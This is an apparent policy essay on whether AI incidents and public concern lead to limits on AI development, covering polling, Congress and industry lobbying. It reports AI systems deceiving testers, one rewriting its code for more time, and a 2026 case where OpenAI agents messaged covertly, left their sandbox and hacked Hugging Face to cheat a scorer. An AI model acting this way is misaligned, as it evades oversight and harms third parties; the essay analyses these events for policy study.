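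Grace (2021) replied that even fire alarms do not work like this. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people surrounded by calm actors stay in their seats even when a fire alarm also rings. Grace thinks that societies rarely come to agree all at once. Concern grows as evidence accumulates and a few people risk embarrassment by speaking early, which makes it easier for others to follow. Fear of looking foolish slows this process but does not stop it. Grace concedes that the process is not obviously up to the challenge, and it would certainly need a longer W than an alarm would.

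Near misses are especially easy to dismiss. Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, writes in *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?* that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". Nothing terrible happens in a near miss, by definition, so one observer may conclude that disaster was close and another that the system was safe all along. Investigations of plane crashes and factory explosions keep finding earlier faults that people had learned to ignore because nothing came of them. An AI system's first attempts at deception would probably be clumsy, and people might find them funny.

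In *The Lemoine Effect*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares add that premature warnings about AI may lead people to ignore later ones. The effect is named after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who drew ridicule for claiming that the company's LaMDA chatbot was sentient. In their account, the most easily alarmed person raises each alarm too early, and others rightly dismiss it given the technology of the day. When the technology improves, the concern is hard to raise again because society has learned not to take it seriously.

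They cite as evidence OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude deceiving their testers, and a research system from Sakana AI trying to rewrite its own code to get more time. They recall that around 2010 people said the world would surely take notice if an AI lied to its creators or tried to escape. Both things have since happened, in small and contrived ways, and drew little reaction.

The effect is plausible, but "all alarms" is too strong, since people do sometimes take up a worry they once laughed at. The effect is also hard to reconcile with the pair's advice to raise the alarm immediately, because premature alarms wear out the public's patience.

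*Will there be warning shots?* (2025) also argues that any disaster people survive will almost certainly come from a system much weaker than a superintelligence, because a superintelligence that wanted to harm people would not make a clumsy attempt and leave them time to recover. It adds that people may draw the wrong lesson from such a disaster. If terrorists used AI to make a bioweapon, companies could say that the real danger was AI in the wrong hands and that they must hurry to build better defences. If the terrorists had tricked the model into helping, companies could say that a smarter model would have seen through the trick.

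Yudkowsky and Soares allow that a minor AI disaster could lead to a ban on superintelligence if officials who already wanted one were ready to use the disaster as an excuse. They compare this to the September 11 attacks, after which the United States overthrew the government of Iraq. That government had little to do with the attacks, but some US officials already wanted to overthrow it and now had an excuse. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause, makes a related point about preparation in *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*. She took the first talking chatbots as a warning because she had already spent years working out what such a thing would mean.

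### What Covid-19 showed

Soares (2022), in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, treated the pandemic as a rehearsal for AI. In early 2021 he advised people to do all they could to make governments sensible about biological risk. His test was whether they could get a ban on gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more transmissible or more lethal. A ban should have been easy, since by his account only about half a dozen researchers cared about the work and no industry backed it. Yet after tens of millions of deaths, he wrote, the campaigners had achieved "approximately nothing". AI has enormous economic forces behind it, and its danger is more abstract.

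Commenters disputed how much one case can prove. They pointed out that governments acted firmly after 9/11 and have sometimes acted before any disaster, as they did in fixing the Y2K computer bug, tracking asteroids, and securing Soviet nuclear weapons under the American Nunn-Lugar programme. A commenter who worked on pandemic policy in Britain had found it easy to influence the government. Another suggested that a warning shot might persuade the leading AI companies to slow down even if no law changed.

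Soares's verdict may also have come too early. He and Yudkowsky acknowledge that by 2025 the United States seemed inclined to stop funding gain-of-function research, although there was little coordination worldwide. One commenter noted that activists normally expect to spend 6 to 10 years getting significant legislation passed, which makes the failure by 2022 much less surprising. But that is at least twice as long as the slower takeoff in Gan's model, so legislation on AI may come too late.

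### The warnings of 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic revealed that Claude Mythos, a model it had not released, could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. The company restricted access to a preview version. The warning came from the company itself rather than from an accident or an outside investigation. Axios reports that the news pushed the Trump administration into "an unprecedented role as industry gatekeeper". This was a real and rapid change, but controlling who gets a finished model does not limit how fast anyone builds the next one.

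The incident disclosed in July was a case of AI systems acting against their developer's wishes. OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, with some of their safeguards reduced. It had meant to keep the agents (copies of a model that carry out long tasks on their own) offline and, in most cases, apart from one another. They communicated anyway, reached the internet and broke into the systems of other companies in the hope of cheating on the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives most of these dates:

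| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first known message for other agents during a training run |
| Late May | An internal team sees agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage, fixes some flaws and later resumes testing |
| 9 July | An agent breaks into a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform |
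| 11 July | Agents break into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 19–20 July | An alert prompts OpenAI to investigate, and it traces the attack to its own models |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a technical report, and METR and Redwood Research publish an independent one |

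The public heard about the attack on Hugging Face within five days and learned who was behind it within ten. Other details came out more slowly. Neither company's first account named Modal. *The runaway OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face also breached a customer* (Nolan, 2026) confirmed Modal's involvement on 29 July. Two days later, ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026) relayed OpenAI's finding that the incident had affected more organisations than the company first reported. OpenAI's August report still left questions open, according to *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

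Recognition took much longer inside OpenAI. The first evidence existed on 12 May and staff saw signs of trouble in late May, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the agents' message board or understand its significance. OpenAI connected the evidence on 20 July, ten weeks after the first message. In Gan's 18-month takeoff, an alarm at the halfway point leaves about three months, so a similar delay would use up most of that time before any government knew. OpenAI also had access to the agents' written reasoning, which outsiders did not.

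Once the facts were public, hardly anyone involved tried to explain them away. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* (Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, 2026) describes the incident as the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models compromising an uninvolved third party from start to finish without human direction. OpenAI called it a "warning shot" for the company and for the world. This is evidence against the more sweeping scepticism about whether warnings will be recognised. Tests had been producing stories of AI systems trying to escape for years, and the Lemoine effect would lead us to expect people to dismiss this incident too. A commenter on Soares's 2022 post cited a prediction market that gave a 7 percent chance that some prominent event would make mainstream AI researchers take the risk more seriously by 2028. That estimate looks far too low after a summer in which more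 than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition for an international way to slow development.

In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra, who took part in the independent investigation, writes that the attack was far more severe than any misalignment companies had previously made public. It felt to her more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She thinks it might be the last warning this clear. The agents were trying to fool an automated scorer and made little effort to hide from people, and later ones could conceal their actions better. Companies could also stop the visible misbehaviour without fixing the underlying problem. If she is right, the usual hope that incidents will accumulate until politicians respond is misplaced, because better systems would produce fewer visible incidents.

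In a 2022 LessWrong discussion, *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction*, one commenter predicted that catching an AI in a clear attempt to subvert security would be an adequate warning. When this happened, it alarmed experts and changed OpenAI's conduct. The company locked away the model most responsible, delayed its most advanced training runs, isolated its test environments more strictly and used more computing power to monitor its agents' reasoning. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally". Another commenter had expected a warning shot to work this way, by changing companies' behaviour without a law. But OpenAI chose these measures and can reverse them, and they do not bind its competitors.

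The incident also did not meet one of the conditions for a public alarm, because it did not disrupt ordinary people's lives. It was sudden, surprised even specialists and was plainly the work of AI, but the victims were technology companies, and OpenAI says that its own customers' data and service were unaffected.

METR wants companies to learn from such cases more systematically, by tracking every incident and having outside experts lead or review investigations of the worst. It had already documented 44 incidents in which agents defied their users, broke out of test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* (2026). Aviation works in much the same way. *Will there be warning shots?* argues that aviation became safe because investigators could find out exactly what went wrong, whereas AI companies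 just retrain a misbehaving model until the behaviour becomes rare. The August reports went further than that, because OpenAI identified several features of its training and testing that contributed, but it could say only that rewarding certain behaviour in training "may have" made the model more likely to attack.

Outside experts cannot investigate an incident they have not heard about, and governments cannot act on it, however willing they are. By OpenAI's own account, about eight weeks passed between the late-May sighting of agents on the internet and the disclosure on 21 July, and the full technical report followed five weeks later. A legal duty to report such sightings promptly could have given governments most of those eight weeks to respond, but only if someone at the company had recognised what the team was seeing.

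### Incidents and executives

The broadest alarm of 2026 came in mid-September, almost eight weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations describes it in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* (2026). A former Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, echoed the claim. Amodei then published an essay calling for a deliberate slowdown, and leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed within 24 hours.

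Martin treats Amodei's essay as the immediate cause of the public's attention and the Hugging Face attack as part of the background. The other background causes are an Anthropic report on users who tried to get help with research relevant to bioweapons, and the growing number of people who use AI or hear scientists warn about it. The timing supports this, because the alarm should have peaked in July if the attack had been enough by itself.

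Some of the executives' concern was unrelated to the attack. On 4 June, more than a month before agents broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause development. It cited its own progress, saying that Claude now wrote more than 80 percent of the company's code and that AI might soon be able to build its successors without much human oversight. Warnings based on indicators like these usually take the longest to reach politicians.

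At OpenAI, the incident is harder to separate from the warning. Altman said that the breach forced the company to pause training, and later that it might have to pace development to give society time to adapt. He also said that OpenAI helped shape the wording of the employees' petition. Most likely, the incidents persuaded people inside the companies, who then persuaded others. This fits Elmore's view that warnings work on people who are already prepared, since the insiders understood what the agents had done and most of the public did not.

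This route is fragile because it depends on executives continuing to say things that could hurt their companies, whereas people can understand why an oil spill matters without the oil company's chief executive explaining it. Martin notes that Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and that AI stocks fell after the September statements.

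It was still unclear how the American government would proceed when Martin wrote on 15 September. Eight weeks without a law is weak evidence for the sceptics, because Congress took 17 months to act on an oil spill that everyone could see. But if Gan's 18-month takeoff had begun on the day of OpenAI's disclosure, a law passed at the same speed would pass one month before the takeoff ended.

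## How visible AI dominance affects public support

Executives can slow down their own companies, but a lasting restriction on all AI companies probably needs voters' support. A slow takeoff might produce that support by itself, as people watch AI overtake them at one kind of work after another.

Majorities in American polls favor slower AI development. But they already did in 2023, when the best models were much weaker, and the evidence that support has grown since then is poor.

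### Majorities for slowing down came early

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking developers to pause training their most powerful models for six months. YouGov polled Americans on the idea and found 58 to 61 percent in favour, depending on the wording. Rethink Priorities (2023) then tried a more neutral version and found 51 percent in favour. Rethink Priorities told respondents that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter, where one of YouGov's versions had said more than 1,000, and that other leaders disagreed. In July, YouGov polled voters for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours stricter regulation, and 72 percent wanted to slow AI down.

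In autumn 2025, the Future of Life Institute published its own survey, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), which measured support for an immediate pause. In 2026, several pollsters asked a simpler question, whether AI is developing too fast. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) gives the Pew Research Center's result from February, and the Economist/YouGov (2026) poll followed in May. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September result from AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC.

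| Date | Source | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Rethink Priorities | 2,444 adults | Support a pause on some AI research? | 51% support, 25% oppose |
| July 2023 | AI Policy Institute/YouGov | 1,001 voters | Slow AI down or speed it up? | 72% slow down, 8% speed up |
| Sept–Oct 2025 | Bryson Gillette | 2,000 adults | Support an immediate pause until safety is proven? | Just under two-thirds support |
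| February 2026 | Gottfried and colleagues | 5,119 adults | Is AI advancing too quickly? | 63% too quickly, 2% too slowly |
| May 2026 | Economist/YouGov | 1,549 adult citizens | Is the pace of AI too fast? | 71% too fast, 2% too slow |
| September 2026 | Labow | 2,140 adults | Is AI in the US developing too quickly? | 64% too quickly, 8% too slowly |

The eight-point gap between February and May probably comes from a difference in the answer options. Pew let people say they were not sure, and 16 percent did, whereas the May answers add up to 100 percent without that option. Leaving out the unsure raises Pew's figure to 75 percent, above May's 71. The apparent fall to 65 percent in YouGov (2026) three weeks later is no more reliable, because about one respondent in eight chose none of the three answers about pace.

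AP-NORC interviewed people in the last week of September, after the Hugging Face attack and the executives' calls for a slowdown. Its figure of 64 percent is about the same as Pew's from February. The two centres worded their questions differently, so the comparison could miss a modest rise, but there is no sign that the summer's warnings caused a large one.

### What changed as AI improved

A pollster has to repeat the same question to show a trend. The clearest repeated questions are about harm and jobs, not the pace of development. They come from Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and a Fox News poll that Balara (2025) describes in *Voters say go slow on AI development*.

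| Americans who say that | Source | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI does more harm than good | Gallup | 40% (2023), 31% (2025) | 39% (2026) |
| AI will reduce the number of US jobs within ten years | Gallup | 73% (2025) | 79% (2026) |
| AI will do more harm than good in their daily lives | Quinnipiac University | 44% (April 2025) | 55% (March 2026) |
| AI will reduce job opportunities | Quinnipiac University | 56% (April 2025) | 70% (March 2026) |
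| AI may make their own job obsolete (workers who are concerned) | Quinnipiac University | 21% (April 2025) | 30% (March 2026) |
| The government does too little to regulate AI | Quinnipiac University | 69% (April 2025) | 74% (March 2026) |
| They are extremely or very worried about AI | Balara | 56% (2023) | 63% (December 2025) |

Public opinion of AI clearly became more negative between 2025 and 2026. But Gallup's longer series shows that people don't always become more worried as AI improves. The share who saw more harm than good in AI fell by nine points between 2023 and 2025, while the models improved greatly, and then returned to almost exactly its 2023 level.

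The biggest change in the Quinnipiac results was in the share of people who believe AI will reduce job opportunities, which rose by 14 points in eleven months. The share who think the government does too little rose by only five points, perhaps partly because most people already thought so.

Most Americans also have not yet noticed AI dominating anything. Gallup asked in 2023 and 2026 how AI compares with people at various tasks, and the public still considers AI worse at every one. The share who think so fell by seven points for driving a car, six for financial advice and five for medical advice, but nearly all of those who changed their minds now see AI as about equal, not better. The polls therefore measure how people feel about a technology they mostly consider inferior to them, and any prediction of how they would react once it plainly outperformed them is an extrapolation.

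### How firm is the support?

People can tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast without giving anything up. In 2023, Rethink Priorities found that half of Americans supported a pause, but 72 percent worried about AI in their daily lives only a little or not at all. Only 4 percent picked AI as the most likely cause of human extinction, while 42 percent picked nuclear war.

Voters still seem to give AI a low priority. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a September 2026 poll in which 1,502 registered voters were asked how much they cared about 13 issues, and AI came last. The sponsor had no motive to make AI look unimportant, since it was a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a former congressional candidate whom the AI industry had campaigned against. Yet in a Fox News poll four months earlier, nearly 8 in 10 voters said it was extremely or very urgent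 for the federal government to deal with AI regulation (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). The results are compatible, because people call AI urgent when asked about it alone but rank it low when they have to weigh it against a dozen other concerns.

Support for a ban also depends heavily on the alternative. In June 2026, AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) gave 1,007 likely voters forced choices between policies. One option was a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe. Voters preferred this ban to no regulation by 63 percent to 17, but preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66 to 21. In the same survey, 82 percent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it.

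About four in five voters accept the principle behind a halt, but only one in five choose a halt when the other option is strong rules. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) similarly found in September that Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it. The AI Policy Institute's wording made standards look attractive because it described guardrails that would prevent AI from evading human control, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee. Some voters might return to the ban if they learned that the standards might not work, but a politician who wants to satisfy worried voters without stopping any AI developers can offer them standards.

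Competition with China weakens public support for caution on AI less than one might expect. In Balara's 2025 report, 8 in 10 voters preferred a careful approach to AI, while 2 in 10 preferred to advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that about 8 in 10 adults in the AP-NORC poll thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that 43 percent considered American leadership in AI extremely or very important, including 54 percent of Republicans and 34 percent of Democrats.

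Some people want their country to lead in AI but also want control of it to be shared. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle surveyed 2,000 American adults in spring 2025 for the research organisation RAND and reported the results in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (2026). On a ten-point scale, 72 percent rated the importance of American leadership at six or higher, and the same share rated their concern about Chinese leadership that high. When asked whom they would trust most to manage increasingly capable AI, respondents most often chose "none of the above", but more than half of those who named an institution chose a multinational or a public-private partnership.

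These questions are still a fairly weak test of public support. "Careful" can mean almost anything, and a respondent can favour care without accepting that China might get ahead. Neither Fox News nor RAND asked about a halt that China ignored, which would have been a harder test.

People can change their opinions quickly when they would have to pay the cost themselves. Draeger (2026), in *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, cites a Politico poll in which support for a new local data centre fell from 37 percent to 12 percent if it would add $50 to the monthly energy bill. A shutdown that raised prices or took away a useful service could turn people against restraining AI just as quickly.

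### Does seeing what AI can do change minds?

A direct experiment would show some people a striking demonstration of AI's abilities, show others nothing, and compare how many in each group support a slowdown. There is very little evidence of this kind. The closest study, by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang, is about forecasts.

In March 2024 Menon and Zhang surveyed 2,440 American adults. Some read that human-level AI might arrive by 2026, others by 2030 or 2060, and a control group read no forecast. Menon and Zhang expected the earlier dates to increase demand for retraining programmes or a universal basic income. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* reports that views on policy hardly changed. According to ScienceBlog, the 2060 forecast produced more worry about job loss, possibly because people found it more believable. Telling people that powerful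 AI is close therefore seems to have little effect. The experiment did not test how people respond when they see it for themselves, and two of the policies it asked about would soften the effects of AI without slowing it.

A public lecture at Harvard University had a much larger effect on beliefs. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed audience members before and after a talk and a two-sided conversation about whether AI could destroy humanity. Their median estimate of the risk, if AI development continues unimpeded, rose from 50 to 70 percent. The people who knew least about the subject shifted most. But the audience had chosen to attend, and its estimate was already extremely high before the talk. Some people may also have given the answer they thought was expected, and a before-and-after survey cannot separate this from the effect of the arguments.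 People who raise their estimate of the risk also may not support a law to address it.

The best international evidence comes from an experiment in Lundgren and Tallberg's *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In December 2025, they showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI and asked which they preferred. Each proposal put either safety or innovation first, gave authority to either governments or companies, and applied either nationally or internationally. These features varied at random, so the experiment could measure how much each one affected people's choices.

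In a study by Lundgren and Tallberg, people chose a proposal about 12 percentage points more often if it put safety first. This effect was around four times as large as that of either other feature. It was also stronger among people who thought AI was risky or unpredictable, or expected it to affect them personally. If visible AI dominance makes more people hold these views, support for caution should rise. However, the link between these views and the preference for safety is only a correlation, because Lundgren and Tallberg did not change anyone's perceptions.

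*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that campaigners should build on everyday worries such as jobs, relationships and mental health, because these can make AI a bigger political issue and create demand for broader safety measures. This could plausibly raise AI from last place among voters' concerns, but politicians might respond only to the everyday worries. Retraining dismissed workers and setting age limits for chatbots would address much of the public anger without affecting the training of AI models.

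### China and other countries

In all seven countries that Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed, respondents strongly supported regulating AI, with the highest support in China, Britain and the United States. The preference for safety over innovation was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, somewhat weaker in Brazil and South Africa, and modest in India. Chinese respondents also leaned toward safety, but the result was not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.07).

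Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in China and India may care more about growth driven by technology. Chinese respondents also preferred government authority to self-regulation by companies, and national rules to international ones. American respondents had no clear preference between national and international rules, while respondents in each of the other five countries preferred international ones. Public support for international governance is therefore weakest in China and the United States, the two countries whose agreement matters most.

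This seems to clash with RAND's finding that Americans trust multinational partnerships, but RAND asked who should run the most capable systems, while Lundgren and Tallberg asked about rules for AI in workplaces, policing and war. Neither group asked people to choose a slowdown. A Chinese citizen who strongly supports regulation may want the state to direct AI development without wanting to delay it.

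Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in Germany, Italy and the United States. Respondents knew little about AI and automation but were widely pessimistic about the effects on jobs, and many wanted government to act. Even so, AI had not become a strongly polarising issue in advanced democracies. This makes broad support possible, but it may also mean that few people feel strongly enough to fight over the issue.

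### Alarm and dependence

As AI becomes more capable, people have more reasons both to oppose it and to keep it. The clearest reason for opposition is the threat to jobs. YouGov (2026) found in May that 74 percent of Americans who were very worried about AI replacing jobs their families depend on were pessimistic about its long-term effects on society, compared with 35 percent of those who were not worried at all. Loss of status is another reason. Quinnipiac found that 80 percent of Americans would be unwilling to take a job with an AI program as their direct supervisor.

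This alarm could grow. Although 70 percent of Americans expected fewer job opportunities, only 30 percent of workers were concerned about their own jobs. Most people expect the harm to fall on somebody else, and many could change their minds if it affected them.

Meanwhile, people are getting used to AI. Gottfried and colleagues found that 49 percent of American adults use chatbots and 24 percent do so every day. Among employed adults, 38 percent use them for work. About six in ten users say chatbots help their productivity, and one in ten say they hurt it. So far only 4 percent of adults use them for companionship, or 5 percent in the Quinnipiac poll. That is too few to decide an election, but someone who stands to lose a companion may oppose a slowdown more strongly than someone who mildly prefers one supports it.

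Heavy users of AI are in some respects more willing to leave its development unrestricted. In Bryson Gillette's survey, 39 percent of daily users supported unrestricted development, as did 52 percent of people who work in AI or machine learning. Regulation was still the most popular approach among daily users. The figures cannot show whether using AI makes people like it or whether enthusiasts use it more. Support for unrestricted development was also 39 percent among people who knew least about what AI can do, while those who knew most wanted stronger regulation.

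Americans' use of AI and their alarm about it have risen together. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37 to 51 percent in the Quinnipiac polls, and the share who expected it to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44 to 55 percent. Young adults use chatbots most, and in the Pew survey they were also the most pessimistic, with 48 percent of those under 30 expecting AI to have a negative effect on society, compared with 37 percent of those 50 and over.

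Other polls contradict this last pattern. The AI Policy Institute found that only 41 percent of voters under 35 were more concerned than excited, compared with 73 percent of those 65 and older, and the May YouGov poll found older people more likely to say that AI was moving too fast. The split may come from how pollsters find their respondents. Pew, Gallup and AP-NORC recruit people at random and find young people more negative about AI. YouGov and the AI Policy Institute use online panels that people volunteer for, which may attract young people who are unusually comfortable with technology. I would give the random samples more weight, and they suggest that familiarity has not yet made people friendlier to AI.

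People can come to depend on AI even if they dislike it, however. A company that has dismissed its translators and rebuilt its work around AI cannot quickly go back. The more companies, hospitals and public offices do this, the more damage a sudden shutdown would cause. A pause on more capable models would be much less disruptive, because everybody would keep the tools they already have. Growing dependence is therefore a bigger obstacle to switching AI off than to halting its development, and is a reason to act before people come to rely on dangerous systems.

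### Losing leverage

Even an alarmed public needs a way to make governments and companies respond. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose that influence even if no AI system rebels and no sudden catastrophe occurs.

They start by arguing that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because of laws and elections, but also because these institutions need people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and cultures need people to create and pass on ideas. An institution that treats people badly enough risks strikes, tax revolts, desertion or refusal to cooperate.

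AI gradually makes companies and governments less dependent on people. Companies that replace workers with cheaper AI gain an advantage, and their competitors have to follow. As wages shrink, governments depend more on taxing AI companies and less on taxing workers. Officials can then use AI to administer and police the state, so they need less human cooperation. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that live on oil revenue and can be less attentive to their citizens.

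People's loss of influence in one area causes losses in another. Companies that grow rich from AI can spend the money on lobbying and shaping public debate, and the resulting laws can speed up the replacement of workers. People might keep the right to vote even as their votes had less and less influence.

Mass job loss to AI might create the largest majority for restraining it just as workers lose their strongest way of enforcing restraint, the strike. Workers who produce half of a company's output can stop the company by striking, but if they produce only a twentieth, management can wait for them to give up.

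One objection is that political power does not depend only on work. Pensioners do little paid work, yet they vote in large numbers and governments take great care not to offend them. A possible reply, based on Kulveit and colleagues' argument, is that pensioners live under institutions that still need human officials, police and soldiers. It is uncertain whether voting rights would remain effective if institutions no longer needed these workers, because no society has tried it.

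Gradual disempowerment, in which people lose leverage as AI replaces their labor, also takes time. If AI spreads through the economy as slowly as electricity did, most people will keep their jobs and their leverage for decades. In an 18-month takeoff inside a few laboratories, they would probably still have both when the decisive choices were made, and the greater danger would be that they had not yet seen a reason to strike. Gradual disempowerment is most serious in a takeoff long enough for AI to replace many workers. Such a takeoff also gives the public the most time to become alarmed, but that alarm has to lead to binding limits before employers and governments no longer need the people demanding them.

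## Political obstacles to turning concern into law

At the start of December 2026, the United States had no federal law limiting the pace of AI development. Most Americans had wanted slower development since at least 2023, and their worries cross party lines, according to the Associated Press' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). Public opinion therefore does not explain the lack of a law. Federal and state governments acted on AI, but none of their main measures limits how fast a company may build more capable models.

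| Measure | Date | Legally binding? | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's frontier AI law | In force since January 2026 | Yes | Requires safety plans and incident reports |
| New York's frontier AI law | Takes effect January 2027 | Yes | Requires much the same |
| Commerce Department order to Anthropic | June 2026 | Yes | Bars foreign nationals from two models |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | 29 September 2026 | No | Companies promise audits and internal controls |
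| National Security Agency request to OpenAI and Anthropic | Reported December 2026 | No | Asks for a pause in one field, cryptography |

American lawmaking favours opponents of a bill, because they need to win at only one of several stages. The bill has to pass the House and the Senate, where it usually takes 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, and then the president has to sign it.

### Washington's answer to the September alarm

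When AI executives urged a slowdown in mid-September, President Trump called the issue a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy". He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) also quotes House Speaker Mike Johnson, who said that companies could slow down if they wanted to but Congress could not impose a moratorium.

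The executives agreed less than they seemed to. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reported that OpenAI supported bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee, while Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups feared that the talks would let the industry police itself. Some House Democrats asked Johnson to delay the coming recess until lawmakers passed safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026).

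Congress had plenty of bills to choose from:

| Sponsors | Main provisions |
|---|---|
| Obernolte (R) and Trahan (D), House | Large developers publish how they handle catastrophic risk; federal law overrides state laws on AI development for three years |
| Lieu (D) and Moran (R), House | Powerful models need a "kill switch"; the Department of Homeland Security can order shutdowns |
| Hawley (R) and Blumenthal (D), Senate | The Energy Department tests advanced models for dangers including loss of control |
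| Warner (D) and Schatz (D), Senate | A safety board sets enforceable standards and sees new models 45 days before release |

A company could obey all four bills and still train its next model as fast as its chips allowed, although a shutdown order could stop a dangerous model and a 45-day review could delay a release.

On 29 September Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass his bill by unanimous consent, which a single objection can block. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), Cruz said the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and that he was working on a different bill with the Republican leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. The Senate never voted, so it is unclear how much support Warner had. His bill would have required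 developers to report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if they posed an imminent threat to national security. Under such a rule, OpenAI might have had to report its agents' unauthorised internet use by late June.

While Cruz was blocking the bill, Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (which belongs to SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence at a White House lunch. Trump called the one-page pact "morally binding". It makes each company responsible for developing its own technology safely, with "four layers of controls and auditing" that include outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. Amodei called the pact only "a start". According to the pact's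 text, turning these steps into law may make sense "over time".

A White House task force chaired by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, manages the Accord. It adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). On 3 December the task force and the companies finally agreed on dates. Each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls by 31 December. It is to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance by then. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

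The companies have four months from signing the Accord to adopt standards, which is more time than Gan's 18-month takeoff leaves after an alarm raised halfway through.

### Many voters, few companies

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups whose members each have a lot at stake tend to defeat large groups whose members each have little at stake. A limit on AI would benefit hundreds of millions of people, but few of them would change their vote over it because they rank AI low among political issues. The cost would fall mainly on a handful of companies and their investors, for whom no political issue matters more.

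Basu reports that Anthropic was planning to sell shares at a valuation above $2 trillion. If investors discount future profits by 10 percent a year, a law that delays all of those profits by one year would reduce the company's value by about 9 percent, or $180 billion. This is only an illustration, since a company could keep earning money from its existing models during a delay, but political spending looks very cheap by comparison. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with Trump, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Matching that amount would take 250,000 people giving $100 each.

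Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz were also among the backers of Leading the Future, a group formed to elect candidates friendly to the industry, which began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. One of its targets was Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's frontier AI law as a state legislator and was running for Congress. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group that supports safeguards.

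It is hard to show that donations changed anyone's position. Trump, for example, had promised during the 2024 campaign to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI, before the Brockmans' gift. Money probably matters more to members of Congress who have no firm view and can see what happened to Bores.

Even politicians who take no donations have an economic reason to hesitate. The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software made up 4 percent of American output in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92 percent of its growth. The category covers more than AI, and much of the equipment comes from abroad, so AI's net contribution was smaller. Still, if a law caused that investment to collapse, voters would feel the loss before the next election, but they wouldn't see any catastrophe the law had prevented.

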